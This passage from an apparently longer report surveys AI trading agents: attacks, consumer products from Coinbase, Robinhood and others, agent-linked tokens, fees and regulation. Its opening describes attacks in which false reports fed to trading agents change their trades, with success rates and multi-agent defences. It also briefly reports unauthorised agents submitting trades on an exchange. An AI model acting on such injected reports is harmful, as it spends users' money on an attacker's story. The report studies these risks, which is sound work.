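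Wang and Saxena's 62% counts any attack that changed the agent's action or the number of shares, including changes that would not have helped the attacker. Their main test agent was a simple program built around GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, but one type of false report still succeeded 93% of the time against the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did no better. Success rates vary with the set-up, and another group's attack on an agent trading Bitcoin worked about 27% of the time.

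Adding more agents helped only in some arrangements. The attacks still worked 74% of the time when several agents debated the decision, but the rate fell to 9% when separate agents reported to a central one. The false story still appeared in the reports, but the agent that made the final decision did not act on it.

The danger grows when many agents read the same feed. *SoK* describes how someone who knows that agents react alike could use one false signal to set off many trades at once. Markets were vulnerable to this before language models. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and US stocks briefly lost about $136 billion. In such a case, courts do not have to decide what a model intended, because the person who planted the story meant to deceive.

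## Which trading agents are offered to the public?

By October 2026, customers of the crypto exchange Coinbase and of Walt, an app inside Telegram, could let ChatGPT or Claude trade leveraged contracts for them. The stockbroker Robinhood had also built agents into its app. These products differ mainly in who holds the money and who approves each trade. Some agents only give advice, some prepare orders for the customer to approve, and some trade in a customer's account on their own. Other projects sell tokens linked to an agent that invests a shared fund.

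### Advice and approval

An agent that only advises leaves the money and the decision with the customer. One example is Coinbase Advisor, an automated adviser that uses AI and Coinbase's data. Coinbase runs it through a subsidiary registered with US regulators as an investment adviser and a commodity trading adviser.

Other agents prepare an order but wait for the user to approve or sign it. TrueNorth, which had about 2,000 test users in late 2025, suggests trades on Hyperliquid and can carry them out from the user's wallet once the user approves. The blockchain network Base offers a plugin that lets an agent build a leveraged trade on Avantis, an exchange for perpetual futures, but the trade takes effect only after the user's wallet signs it.

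Approving every order is practical if an agent trades a few times a day, but not if it is supposed to trade overnight, so most of the larger products make approval optional.

### Agents on crypto accounts

Companies give customers very different amounts of protection by default. The table is based on the companies' own documents, including those of Kraken, a crypto exchange, and NOFX, a free open-source program. The details for Walt come from *You Can Now Let ChatGPT or Claude Trade Crypto Futures for You* (Daodu, 2026).

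| Product | Live orders by default | Can the agent withdraw money? |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Allowed once the customer grants trading permission, with no cap on order size | No |
| Walt | Off | No |
| Kraken | Off | Only if the customer adds that permission |
| NOFX | On once the customer starts the program, with leverage of up to 5x | On Hyperliquid, the program holds a key that can move the money |

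Walt's agents can open and close perpetual futures, set stop-loss and take-profit orders, and watch positions around the clock. They trade from a dedicated account funded by the customer, who can disconnect them at any time. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that the exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have also introduced features for trading agents. Nof1's planned platform, where the public could build their own agents, would join this group if it lets those agents trade without approval.

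### Coinbase in detail

Coinbase opened customer accounts to outside agents in June 2026. Customers connect an AI app through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets models use outside services. EconoTimes' *Armstrong Highlights Coinbase Agent Trading for Perpetual Contracts* (2026) reports that Coinbase described agent trading of crypto derivatives at the launch and extended it to several markets in August. Only eligible accounts outside the US can use agents to trade perpetual futures, according to The Defiant's *Coinbase Opens Deribit-Powered Perpetuals to AI Agents* (2026). For US customers, Coinbase's agent documentation lists futures with an expiry date.

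Coinbase's *Unlock the power of derivatives trading* advertises leverage of up to 50x, at which a price move of less than 2% triggers liquidation. Structured Retail Products' *Coinbase rolls out leveraged stock perpetual futures for non US traders* gives a maximum of 10x for perpetual futures on single stocks. The agent documentation sets no lower leverage cap for orders from a model. Agents pay the same fees as people who trade on Coinbase's advanced platform.

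By mid-November, Coinbase had added limits that its own servers enforce, according to Bulusu (2026) in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*. A customer can cap the value of each order and the total value of orders over the past 24 hours, and a cap of zero stops all new orders. Customers can still close positions, so a cap does not trap them in a losing trade.

These caps slow an agent down but do not limit its total exposure. Under a daily cap of $1,000, an agent could build up $10,000 of positions in ten days. The caps also do not apply to transfers between a customer's portfolios, so an agent with access to two portfolios might be able to move more money into a losing one.

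Whether customers approve each order depends on the AI app they connect. In Coinbase's tests, Claude's web version showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order straight away. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that the web version placed. This behavior comes from the models and apps rather than from checks by the exchange, so an update could change it.

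Coinbase requires approval in its official ChatGPT plugin, where US users confirm each order on a confirmation card. But the plugin does not support international perpetual futures, so customers who want to trade those have to connect without the confirmation cards. Order previews are also unavailable for international futures with an expiry date. In its guide for agents, Coinbase instructs them to get explicit approval of the exact order and its risk, but this protection works only if the model follows the instruction.

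Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it only with money they are willing to risk. However, these portfolios support only ordinary purchases and sales of crypto, and customers can trade US futures only from their default portfolio. In its guide for agents, Coinbase also instructs them to mention separate portfolios only if the user asks about such portfolios or about limiting the agent's access.

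### NOFX: leverage set by the user

NOFX runs on the user's own computer and sends orders to the Binance, Hyperliquid or Aster exchange. The user picks a model such as DeepSeek or Qwen, and the program sends it market data and a summary of its last 20 cycles, typically every three minutes. The user sets the maximum leverage, up to 50x for Bitcoin and Ether and 20x for other coins, and the model chooses any level below that.

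The program also limits each Bitcoin or Ether position to 10 times the account's value and each position in another coin to 1.5 times. It keeps the margin in use below 90% of the account and requires each trade's profit target to be at least twice as far from the entry price as its stop-loss.

At the default of 5x, the margin rule limits effective leverage to about 4.5, but at 50x the same rules allow much more. For example, a Bitcoin position and an Ether position, each worth 10 times the account, would use only 40% of it as margin and produce an effective leverage of 20. With cross margin, a 5% fall in both coins would wipe out the account.

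The developers label 5x leverage as safe and 50x as very high risk, and recommend testing with small amounts. They say the model accounts for volatility when it chooses leverage. DXRG's DXAP agents could also choose their leverage, but they used 5x for both calm and volatile coins.

Using NOFX also requires more trust than using an exchange's own service. To trade on Hyperliquid, the user gives the program the private key to an Ethereum wallet, and anyone who obtains that key can empty the wallet. The developers recommend a dedicated wallet for this reason. When they wrote these instructions, they still listed stronger encryption of stored exchange keys as a planned feature.

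### Robinhood and other stockbrokers

Robinhood offers trading agents to the largest mainstream audience. In May 2026 it let technically minded customers connect their own agents, and in late September it began offering built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user could choose either of two OpenAI models or Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and then gave instructions in plain English, such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". The brokers eToro and Public also let customers connect outside agents.

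More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents by late September. The company reported that agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. If all those transactions came from these accounts, each account would average about 200 a day, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

Robinhood's built-in agent trades from a dedicated account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time. Customers approve each trade by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Outside agents can trade without confirmation if the customer has told them to, according to the *Agentic Trading overview*. Outside agents can place trades only in the dedicated account, but they can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

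Robinhood wrote its *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the agent before its release, so the public terms may differ. The agreement let testers set up automations that ran as often as every minute and kept trading until the tester paused or deleted them. Testers could also use a margin account, in which they could lose more than they had put in. Pausing the agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received.

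Stopping an agent is riskier in a leveraged account. If a customer revokes an agent's access while it holds a perpetual future, the position can stay open with nobody managing it. The customer then has to close it or rely on any stop-loss order already in place.

### Who bears the loss

Coinbase and Robinhood both make customers bear the losses. Coinbase does not guarantee that an agent's actions will be accurate, and it makes customers "solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing" trades. Robinhood's customers "assume all risk" for orders their AI agent places. Both companies nonetheless offer ways for agents to trade without the customer reviewing each trade.

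Robinhood's agreement with its testers went further and made them responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not they intended it. The company told Roberts that hosting agents is not financial advice, and compared an agent's suggestions to those from the internet or a friend. Roberts thinks it is unclear who would be legally liable.

A customer can still dispute a trade. Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. That comparison would help the customer more if the software had malfunctioned than if a vague instruction had led to a bad trade.

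### Tokens linked to an agent

Some crypto projects raise money by selling a token and present an AI agent as the manager of the project's funds. Buyers give up control of their money and usually cannot check whether an agent is trading at all. Yu, Zhao and Sui examined this market in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. Yu and Sui work at the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital, and Zhao works at the blockchain developer Ava Labs. Their employers could benefit from a healthy market in agents, so the three had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

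Of the ten projects surveyed, only three actively traded pooled funds, and outsiders could not verify that software made those trades. One of the three, Alpha Arena, traded money belonging to Nof1, and the other two traded money raised from token buyers. Of the remaining seven projects, two followed passive strategies, such as earning interest on deposits, and five gave advice or simulated trades. The team behind the agent framework ElizaOS said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

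Yu, Zhao and Sui also studied 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, using data through February 2026. In total, the projects' treasuries were up $34.3 million, mostly in unrealized gains, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens were down $191.7 million. Results varied widely between projects.

| Token | Wallets | Holders' combined result | Median result | Wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
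| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | 23.7% |
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | About −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | 26.1% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | About −$166 million | −$29.69 | 6.2% |
| Seven others | 81,642 | About −$54 million | −$21.05 to $0 | 4.3% to 27.5% |

Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets, but its loss was almost as large as the combined net loss of all 11 projects. One of its wallets lost $56.7 million, about a fifth of the token's peak market value. That wallet probably did not belong to an ordinary customer.

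It may not have lost that much cash either. Yu, Zhao and Sui inferred trades from daily balances, so their method counts tokens a wallet received for free as purchases at that day's price. A founder who received tokens at the peak and kept them would appear to have lost a large amount of money. The $191.7 million is therefore a rough estimate of what buyers lost, and the medians show that most wallets lost very little.

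The gains were also concentrated in the best-performing 1% of profitable wallets. These 2,590 wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. In their summary, Yu, Zhao and Sui call them the top 1% of wallets, but they were only about 0.3% of all holders. The researchers compare this pattern to payouts in Ponzi and pyramid schemes, but stress that they are not accusing the projects of fraud.

A token could also fall while the project's treasury made money. The ai16z token's market value peaked at $2.7 billion and its treasury peaked separately at $23 million, or about $118 of market value for each dollar in the fund. Even an excellent trading agent could not have justified that valuation through trading alone. Agent tokens fell by an average of 93% from their highs, while Solana's coin fell 54% from its peak to its low during the study.

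### Who earns when customers lose

Exchanges collect fees on every trade, whether or not the customer profits. Suppose an agent manages a $1,000 account at an effective leverage of 10 and opens and closes one $10,000 position a day. At Hyperliquid's standard rate, it pays $9 a day in fees, or $270 over 30 days. Without leverage, the 30-day total would be $27. An exchange earns more when agents trade often with high leverage, although it loses future fees if customers run out of money or leave.

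In DX Terminal Pro, most of the 2.3% swap fee went to the protocol, which collected roughly $400,000. The rest went to the people who funded the pools. Builders can also earn from referrals. NOFX's instructions include sign-up links for Binance and Aster that give users a fee discount, and exchanges commonly pay the owners of such links a share of the fees.

Brokers and AI companies can charge for the model as well. Robinhood planned to offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for free until the end of 2026 and to charge standard rates for the other models. Its executives expect the cost of most transactions to be negligible, but an agent that makes frequent decisions can be expensive. DXRG's test of 416 trading decisions with Claude Fable 5 cost about 49 cents per decision. At that price, an agent deciding every 15 minutes would cost $47 a day and use up $1,000 in three weeks. The cheaper Qwen model in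 the same test would cost about $2 a day.

Robinhood's longer-term revenue may depend on whether agents help customers. Mazzilli's *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood* describes the size of the edge that agents give investors as a key question for the company.

Agent platforms earn fees on trading volume whether or not token holders make money. Virtuals Protocol, which had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, requires buyers to acquire the platform's token before they can buy any agent's token. Each new agent can therefore raise demand for the platform's token, even if that agent never makes a profitable trade.

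### Do better instructions help?

In DX Terminal Pro, users who gave concrete instructions finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who made vague requests, but DXRG did not assign the instructions at random. For example, experienced traders may write better instructions and also watch their accounts more closely.

Users may also have been succeeding before they gave concrete instructions, because Barton and colleagues counted exit conditions and changes to settings as concrete. A user whose token has risen 40% has a reason to tell the agent when to sell, while a user who is losing is more likely to ask it to do better. To rule this out, DXRG would have to compare instructions that users gave before their first trade.

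Among the 87 owners who used only the sliders and strategy forms, 41% succeeded, with an uncertainty range of about 31% to 51%. Even the low end is well above the 16.2% for all accounts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But Barton and colleagues singled out this group because it had the highest rate of any active group, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

Accounts with mostly Chinese strategy text finished in profit more often than those with mostly English text. The agents ran on a Chinese model, Qwen, which may handle Chinese instructions better. But users who wrote in Chinese also differed in how active they were and how specific their strategies were, so the researchers do not attribute the result to language alone.

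A provider could test this by showing a random half of its new users a form that asks for an exit rule and a maximum loss. The form might help even if it did not raise profits, because an agent can follow a rule like "sell if the price falls 10%" and software can check that it did, while neither is possible with an instruction like "pick winners".

### Documented losses and attacks

Companies rarely publish their customers' results, so few losses from individual accounts are documented. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports one of the largest, in which an AI trading bot mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. Coinbase's ban on withdrawals would block a transfer like this, but a limit on leverage would not.

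Exchanges also face agents that no customer has authorised. The research lab Transluce reports that agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on September 19 and 20, 2026. According to Ang, all the trades failed.

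## What have regulators done?

As of December 2026, no regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have adopted a binding rule specifically for AI trading agents. Regulators have published warnings and guidance about AI, and older rules on leverage, order checks and false advertising still apply. Those rules mostly place duties on firms such as brokers and exchanges, so they do little for someone who runs free software on a decentralised exchange. Europe restricts leverage much more strictly than the US, which opened perpetual futures to the public in 2026.

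### Leverage caps in Europe

The EU limits leverage through rules on contracts for difference (CFDs), in which a trader and a provider settle the change in an asset's price in cash. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, temporarily capped the leverage firms could offer the public on CFDs. National regulators later adopted permanent versions. The caps range from 30:1 on major currency pairs to 5:1 on single stocks and 2:1 on cryptocurrencies.

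Crypto exchanges sell perpetual futures, which are very similar to CFDs. On February 24, ESMA (2026) told firms that these contracts probably fall under the CFD measures. ESMA treats funding payments as equivalent to the overnight financing charge on a CFD, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Says Crypto Perpetual Futures Are CFDs, Targeting a $60 Trillion Market*. Firms cannot avoid the measures by adding their own protections, such as an insurance fund. ESMA presented its statement as a reminder of existing obligations, so firms got no transition period. But it left them to assess each product, and enforcement is up to national regulators. Malta's regulator, the MFSA, licenses several large crypto exchanges and passed on the reminder in its *Circular on ESMA Public Statement Identifying Derivatives within the Scope of CFDs* (2026).

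Under a 2:1 cap, a trader must put up at least half of a position's value. The provider must start closing positions once the account falls below half of the required margin, and customers cannot lose more than the money in their accounts. The table compares this cap with the higher leverage available elsewhere for an agent that puts $1,000 behind a long Bitcoin position.

| Leverage | Exposure | Price fall that wipes out the $1,000 | Price fall that triggers forced closing | Chance of forced closing within a day | Within 17 days |
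|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 (EU cap) | $2,000 | 50% | 25% | Almost zero | Under 0.2% |
| 20x | $20,000 | 5% | 3.75% | 8% | 67% |
| 50x | $50,000 | 2% | 1% | 65% | 91% |

The chances assume that Bitcoin's price moves randomly with its 2025 volatility of about 2.2% a day. The 20x row uses Hyperliquid's liquidation rule, and the 50x row assumes an exchange that liquidates a position once it has lost half its margin.

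The cap applies to every crypto position, so it also limits effective leverage. Under a 2:1 cap, Claude's $10,259 account in Alpha Arena could have held at most about $20,500 of positions, roughly a quarter of the $79,363 it did hold. Even 2:1 leverage is more than the growth formula recommends for someone who simply holds Bitcoin.

The best evidence that leverage caps help comes from human currency traders in the US. In 2010, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, limited retail traders' leverage to 50:1. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2019) found that trading volume fell by 23% and high-leverage traders' losses shrank by 40%. A cap should help most trading agents too, because smaller positions cost less in fees.

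The UK went further than the EU. In January 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned firms from selling crypto derivatives to retail customers at any leverage. In October 2025 it let those customers buy crypto exchange-traded notes again, but it kept the ban on derivatives and does not appear to have lifted it since.

A wider UK regime for crypto firms starts on October 25, 2027, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes landmark crypto rules*. Trading platforms and intermediaries will then need FCA authorisation and must follow rules against insider trading and market manipulation. Until then, the FCA oversees only advertising and money-laundering controls in ordinary crypto trading.

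### Perpetual futures open to the US public

US residents had little access to perpetual futures before 2026 unless they disguised their location with a VPN, according to Fortune (2026). On May 29 the CFTC approved a Bitcoin perpetual on Kalshi, a prediction market (Markets Media, *CFTC Approves Perpetual Contracts*, 2026). The same day, its staff agreed that Coinbase's US brokerage could treat perpetuals on Deribit, an exchange Coinbase owns, as foreign futures. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) describes these as coordinated steps towards a domestic framework.

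Kalshi's approval covers only Bitcoin and other digital commodities with "deep, active, and continuous" spot markets, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Market That Never Sleeps*. Another law firm, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, says the CFTC's accompanying policy statement for other exchanges is not binding.

The approvals depend on classifying a perpetual as a future rather than a swap, the US legal category for many other derivatives. The distinction matters for Coinbase because US brokers may send ordinary customers' orders to foreign futures exchanges, but those customers may trade swaps only on CFTC-designated exchanges. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, sued in June, arguing that the CFTC "overrode Congress's definition" of a swap (Law360's *CME Group Sues CFTC Over Perpetual Contracts Approval*). In an October filing, the CFTC replied that CME had shown no immediate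 financial harm from the new competition (EconoTimes' *CFTC Challenges CME Lawsuit Over US Crypto Perpetual Futures* (2026)). If the court accepts this argument, it may never decide whether a perpetual is a future.

Perpetuals on individual US stocks followed on November 3. The CFTC allowed them to take effect by letting its 45-day review period expire, according to Ledger Insights' *CFTC turns Cboe’s own words against it in stock perpetuals lawsuit* (2026). Several began trading on Kalshi the same day. *The CFTC Cleared Perpetual Futures on Individual U.S. Stocks to Trade* (2026) reports that these contracts count as security futures, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and investment advice, also oversees them.

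A group backed by the options exchange Cboe sued almost immediately, accusing the CFTC of putting investors at risk (Law360's *CFTC Sued As It Allows Single-Stock Perp Contracts Trading*). Both CME and Cboe would lose business if customers moved to perpetuals. CFTC chair Michael Selig defends the contracts partly on the grounds of competition, arguing that they will challenge exchanges with near-monopolies and save traders the cost of replacing expiring contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC's Selig defends perps as competition with incumbents grows*).

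US law has no equivalent of Europe's 2:1 cap on crypto leverage. A clearing house, which guarantees futures trades, has to collect enough margin to cover at least 99% of price moves over at least one day. If Bitcoin's returns followed a bell curve with a volatility of 2.2% a day, a margin of 5.1% would be enough, allowing leverage of almost 20x. Clearing houses generally require more because large moves in crypto prices are more common than a bell curve implies. For security futures, federal rules have required at least 15% margin from customers since 2020, which limits leverage to about 6.7x. If that minimum applies unchanged to the new stock perpetuals, US customers will get less leverage on them than the 10x that Coinbase advertises abroad.

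Selig has said that the CFTC's framework would "limit excessive leverage", according to Unchained, but the agency has not made that a formal rule. In October it asked for comments on how to regulate leveraged crypto transactions using its existing powers (Law360's *CFTC Floats Framework For Crypto Cos. Offering Leverage*). The 2026 approvals cover the contracts but not who or what places the orders. For now, Coinbase has chosen to offer its US customers' agents only futures that expire.

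### Older rules on automated orders

Rules on automated trading generally apply whether a formula or a language model picks the trade. In the US, the most important is the SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to check each order before it goes out. Their systems must block orders that exceed a preset credit limit, look like mistakes in price or size, or would break trading rules. The broker, not the customer, must control these checks.

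The SEC brought its first case under the rule against the broker Knight Capital, which it fined $12 million. On August 1, 2012, Knight's faulty software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The checks the rule requires should also stop a trading agent that gets stuck in a loop and sends orders it can't pay for. They would not stop an agent from losing $1,000 through 200 small, properly priced but badly chosen trades, which is much closer to what the agents in DXRG's fleets did.

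In 2015 the CFTC proposed more direct rules for derivatives, called Regulation AT, which would have made some algorithmic traders register and keep their source code available to the government. After strong opposition to the source-code provision, the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing disruptive trading. A regulator could learn little from source code about why a language model agent made a trade, and would need the model version, the prompt and the data the model was shown at the time.

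EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. A trading agent fits this definition. Investment firms that trade this way must test their algorithms, set limits, monitor orders in real time and be able to cancel all orders at once. But people who trade their own money through a broker's app are usually not investment firms, so these duties don't apply to them. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because its list of high-risk financial uses covers credit scoring and life and health insurance but not trading.

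India has the most relevant rules for retail traders. Under a framework that the Securities and Exchange Board of India issued in 2025, exchanges give algorithmic orders an identifier to make them traceable. Brokers are responsible for algorithms offered through their systems and for handling complaints. Customers who write their own algorithm have to register it only if it sends more than 10 orders a second, which an agent making one decision every few minutes would never do. Sellers of "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see or reproduce, must register as research analysts and keep a research report on each algorithm. A language model agent would be hard to classify as anything but a black box. The framework covers Indian exchanges, so it does not help an Indian customer whose agent trades on Hyperliquid.

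Hong Kong and Singapore have addressed the issue through the firms they license. In 2024 Hong Kong's securities regulator classified investment advice from language models as a high-risk use and told firms to have a person review the output before it reaches the client. Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk in 2025 that explicitly included agents. Neither set of guidance is aimed at customers, so people in either city who connect an agent to their own crypto wallet are largely not covered.

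### Warnings and false claims

Regulators have been quicker to act against people who lie about AI. In a 2024 advisory, the CFTC warned the public about trading bots advertised with returns of tens of thousands of percent or a 100% success rate. Such schemes had cost customers tens of millions of dollars, and one took almost 30,000 bitcoins, then worth about $1.7 billion. These were frauds, so the losses don't show how a genuine trading agent performs.

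The SEC has brought similar cases using its ordinary powers against misleading statements. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Later that year, the SEC settled with Rimar Capital, which had raised nearly $4 million while describing an AI trading platform that it did not have. The same law would also cover a company that invented its agents' returns, but a company does not break these rules by offering agents if it discloses that most of them lose money.

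In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that used predictive software to guide investors. They would have had to find conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralise those that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. For example, a broker could not have used software that encouraged customers to trade more so that the broker would earn more. The industry objected that the rule defined the technology so broadly that it could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, eleven months before Robinhood let customers connect their own agents.

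Guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, deals with agents more directly. Its report for 2026 was the first to include a section on generative AI (FINRA, 2025). In January 2026, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* listed "trade execution agents" that analyse markets, create strategies and place trades with varying levels of human oversight. But FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) states that these observations create no new requirements and that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

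FINRA gave its most specific advice in its report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026. The suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

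The advice to keep agents out of trading systems seems to be about agents that firms use in their own operations, so it may not apply to the trading agents that the industry has started offering to customers. The SEC has also put AI on its list of inspection subjects for 2027, which includes complex products and threats from advanced AI (Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

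In Europe, ESMA told investment firms in 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI, including when staff use outside tools such as ChatGPT. In 2025 it warned the public that general AI tools are not authorised to give investment advice and may rely on outdated or wrong information. Neither document prevents a customer from letting such a tool trade in their account.

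### Who answers for an agent's order?

The account's owner normally pays for an agent's mistakes, as Finder also concludes. Coinbase's and Robinhood's terms put the losses on the customer. A contract can make the customer pay for losses without removing the company's duties to its regulator. In the US, those duties depend on what the company does for the customer.

| Party | Duties under existing US rules | What is unclear |
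|---|---|---|
| Owner | Must not use the agent to commit fraud or manipulate a market | Liability for conduct the owner did not intend |
| App | May have to register if it is paid to manage accounts or give personal advice | Whether an outside model's choices count as the app's advice |
| Model company | Few specific duties when it supplies a general-purpose model | When it would have to register |
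| Broker | Must check orders, keep records and act in the customer's best interest when it recommends a trade | Whether an agent's suggestion is the broker's recommendation |
| Exchange | Must watch for manipulation and disruptive trading | Whether it should treat agents' orders differently |

The app may face more legal risk than its terms of service suggest. Anyone paid for advice on futures generally has to register with the CFTC as a commodity trading adviser. The CFTC exempts publishers that give every customer the same general advice, but not advisers that direct a client's account or tailor advice to the client's positions. An agent that reads a customer's balance and chooses the trade does both. The app could argue that it only connects the customer to somebody else's model, but no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

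Whether a stockbroker is giving financial advice may depend on where the agent comes from. A customer who connects an outside agent has chosen it independently, and the broker can plausibly say that it only carried out the orders. Robinhood's view is that hosting agents is not financial advice, but this is harder to defend when the broker builds the agent into its own app and the agent suggests a stock.

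In June 2026 seven House Democrats, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents. They noted that brokers offered agents while disclaiming any duty to supervise or audit them, and that AI companies operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework". The questions included whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. They requested answers by July 31, but the SEC does not appear to have published a reply.

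In May, SEC Chairman Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them. That covers a broker's built-in agent fairly well, but not an outside agent, which the customer has arguably deployed.

### Decentralised exchanges and software at home

Suppose someone in Germany runs NOFX at home with a Chinese model and trades on Hyperliquid at 20x. The developers only published free code, the model company only returned text, and Hyperliquid's software accepted the order because the margin was sufficient. No broker checked the order, and no firm in the EU sold the contract. The 2:1 cap in German law applies to firms that market, distribute or sell CFDs to retail customers, and it does not stop an individual from using software abroad.

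Regulators can still take enforcement action against decentralised projects if they can identify who runs them. In 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who governed a leveraged trading protocol by vote. The following year, a court ruled that the group counted as a legal person, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. Hyperliquid also has developers and operators whom a regulator could try to hold responsible. But closing a website would do little to stop an agent that sends its orders directly to the exchange's software.

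US regulators are trying to decide which parts of these systems should count as brokers or exchanges. Atkins wants the SEC to write rules on how those definitions apply to trading on a blockchain, where one program can execute a trade, manage the collateral and settle the transaction. In April 2026, SEC staff issued a statement on when the operators of certain trading interfaces have to register as brokers. In a submission to the SEC, Solana (2026) argues that registration should depend on whether somebody performs the work of an intermediary. This test would generally exempt an exchange's software alone and interfaces that never hold customers' money. It is reasonable for tools that carry out a person's decisions, but less suited to tools that choose the trades themselves.

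In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed barring regulated exchanges from carrying out retail customers' trades on decentralised markets (EconoTimes' *U.K. FCA Plans to Bar Retail DeFi Trades Through Regulated Exchanges* (2026)). Companies that provide decentralised finance services would need authorisation, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. FCA Proposes Limits on Regulated Firms’ DeFi Access* (2026), and the FCA expects to publish final guidance in January 2027. These rules would make decentralised markets harder for casual customers to reach, but people who already have their own wallet and agent could still trade without going through a regulated firm.

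Regulated US exchanges may also let members of the public trade directly, without a broker. Some now do, and Selig has asked CFTC staff to write a rule for these exchanges, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency’s Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026). When an agent trades this way, the exchange is the only firm left to check its orders.

### Are the existing rules enough?

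Atkins thinks that AI does not need an entirely new set of rules. He sees it as the latest in a line of tools from the telegraph to the electronic order book, and argues that rules written for today's models would soon be out of date. The speed of change supports that argument. For example, regulators writing a rule in 2024 to require approval for each order would have had to anticipate apps that let customers switch approval off.

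Foster and Sherman accept that AI could help investors, but they doubt the current rules are sufficient. They urged the SEC to return to the issues in its abandoned 2023 proposal and asked whether Congress needs to pass new legislation. They also worry that agents trained on similar data could trade alike and make market stress worse. Atkins acknowledges a similar danger, that errors could spread quickly if many firms adopt the same tools, but proposes no specific remedy.

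International bodies are mostly between these positions. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, wants firms to keep appropriate human oversight and risk controls as AI takes on more work, according to *US Lawmakers Push SEC for Answers*. The Financial Stability Board concluded in 2024 that existing rules address many of the weaknesses AI creates, but asked authorities to check whether those rules go far enough. Its main concerns included dependence on a few AI suppliers and models that cause many firms to trade in the same direction. In 2025 the Bank of England raised the possibility that trading models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

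Existing rules work reasonably well against false advertising, runaway orders and people who use agents to cheat. They are weakest against herding, because each order can be legal and of normal size. A broker sees only its own customers' orders, and an exchange sees all the orders on its market but usually can't tell that a thousand of them came from the same model. US stock exchanges pause trading in a share after a very sharp move, which limits the damage whatever the cause, but crypto exchanges generally keep trading.

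An identifier like India's would be a simple first step. If orders showed which model and harness had produced them, an exchange could measure how often agents trade together before anyone decided whether to limit them. Honest labelling would be hard to enforce on a decentralised exchange. Other traders could also exploit agents even more easily if they could see the labels, so only the exchange and its regulator should have access to them.

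In the US, a rule for agents that trade derivatives would most likely come from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Its chair, Selig, describes derivatives markets as "increasingly autonomous ecosystems", according to Charltons Quantum, and in March 2026 set up a task force to help develop a regulatory framework for, among other things, "AI and autonomous systems" (Orrick's *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force* (2026)). The CFTC does not appear to have proposed any rules for trading agents since then.

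## Are live trading arenas informative as tests, and are they dangerous?

A few weeks of live trading can show how an agent behaves, such as how large its positions are and whether it follows its rules, but not whether it trades profitably, because luck affects returns too much over so short a time. The dangers are harder to measure. Alpha Arena attracted bettors and probably imitators, and at least one crypto exchange now runs its own AI contest, but no published study appears to measure how much money the public has lost as a result.

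### What a live test offers

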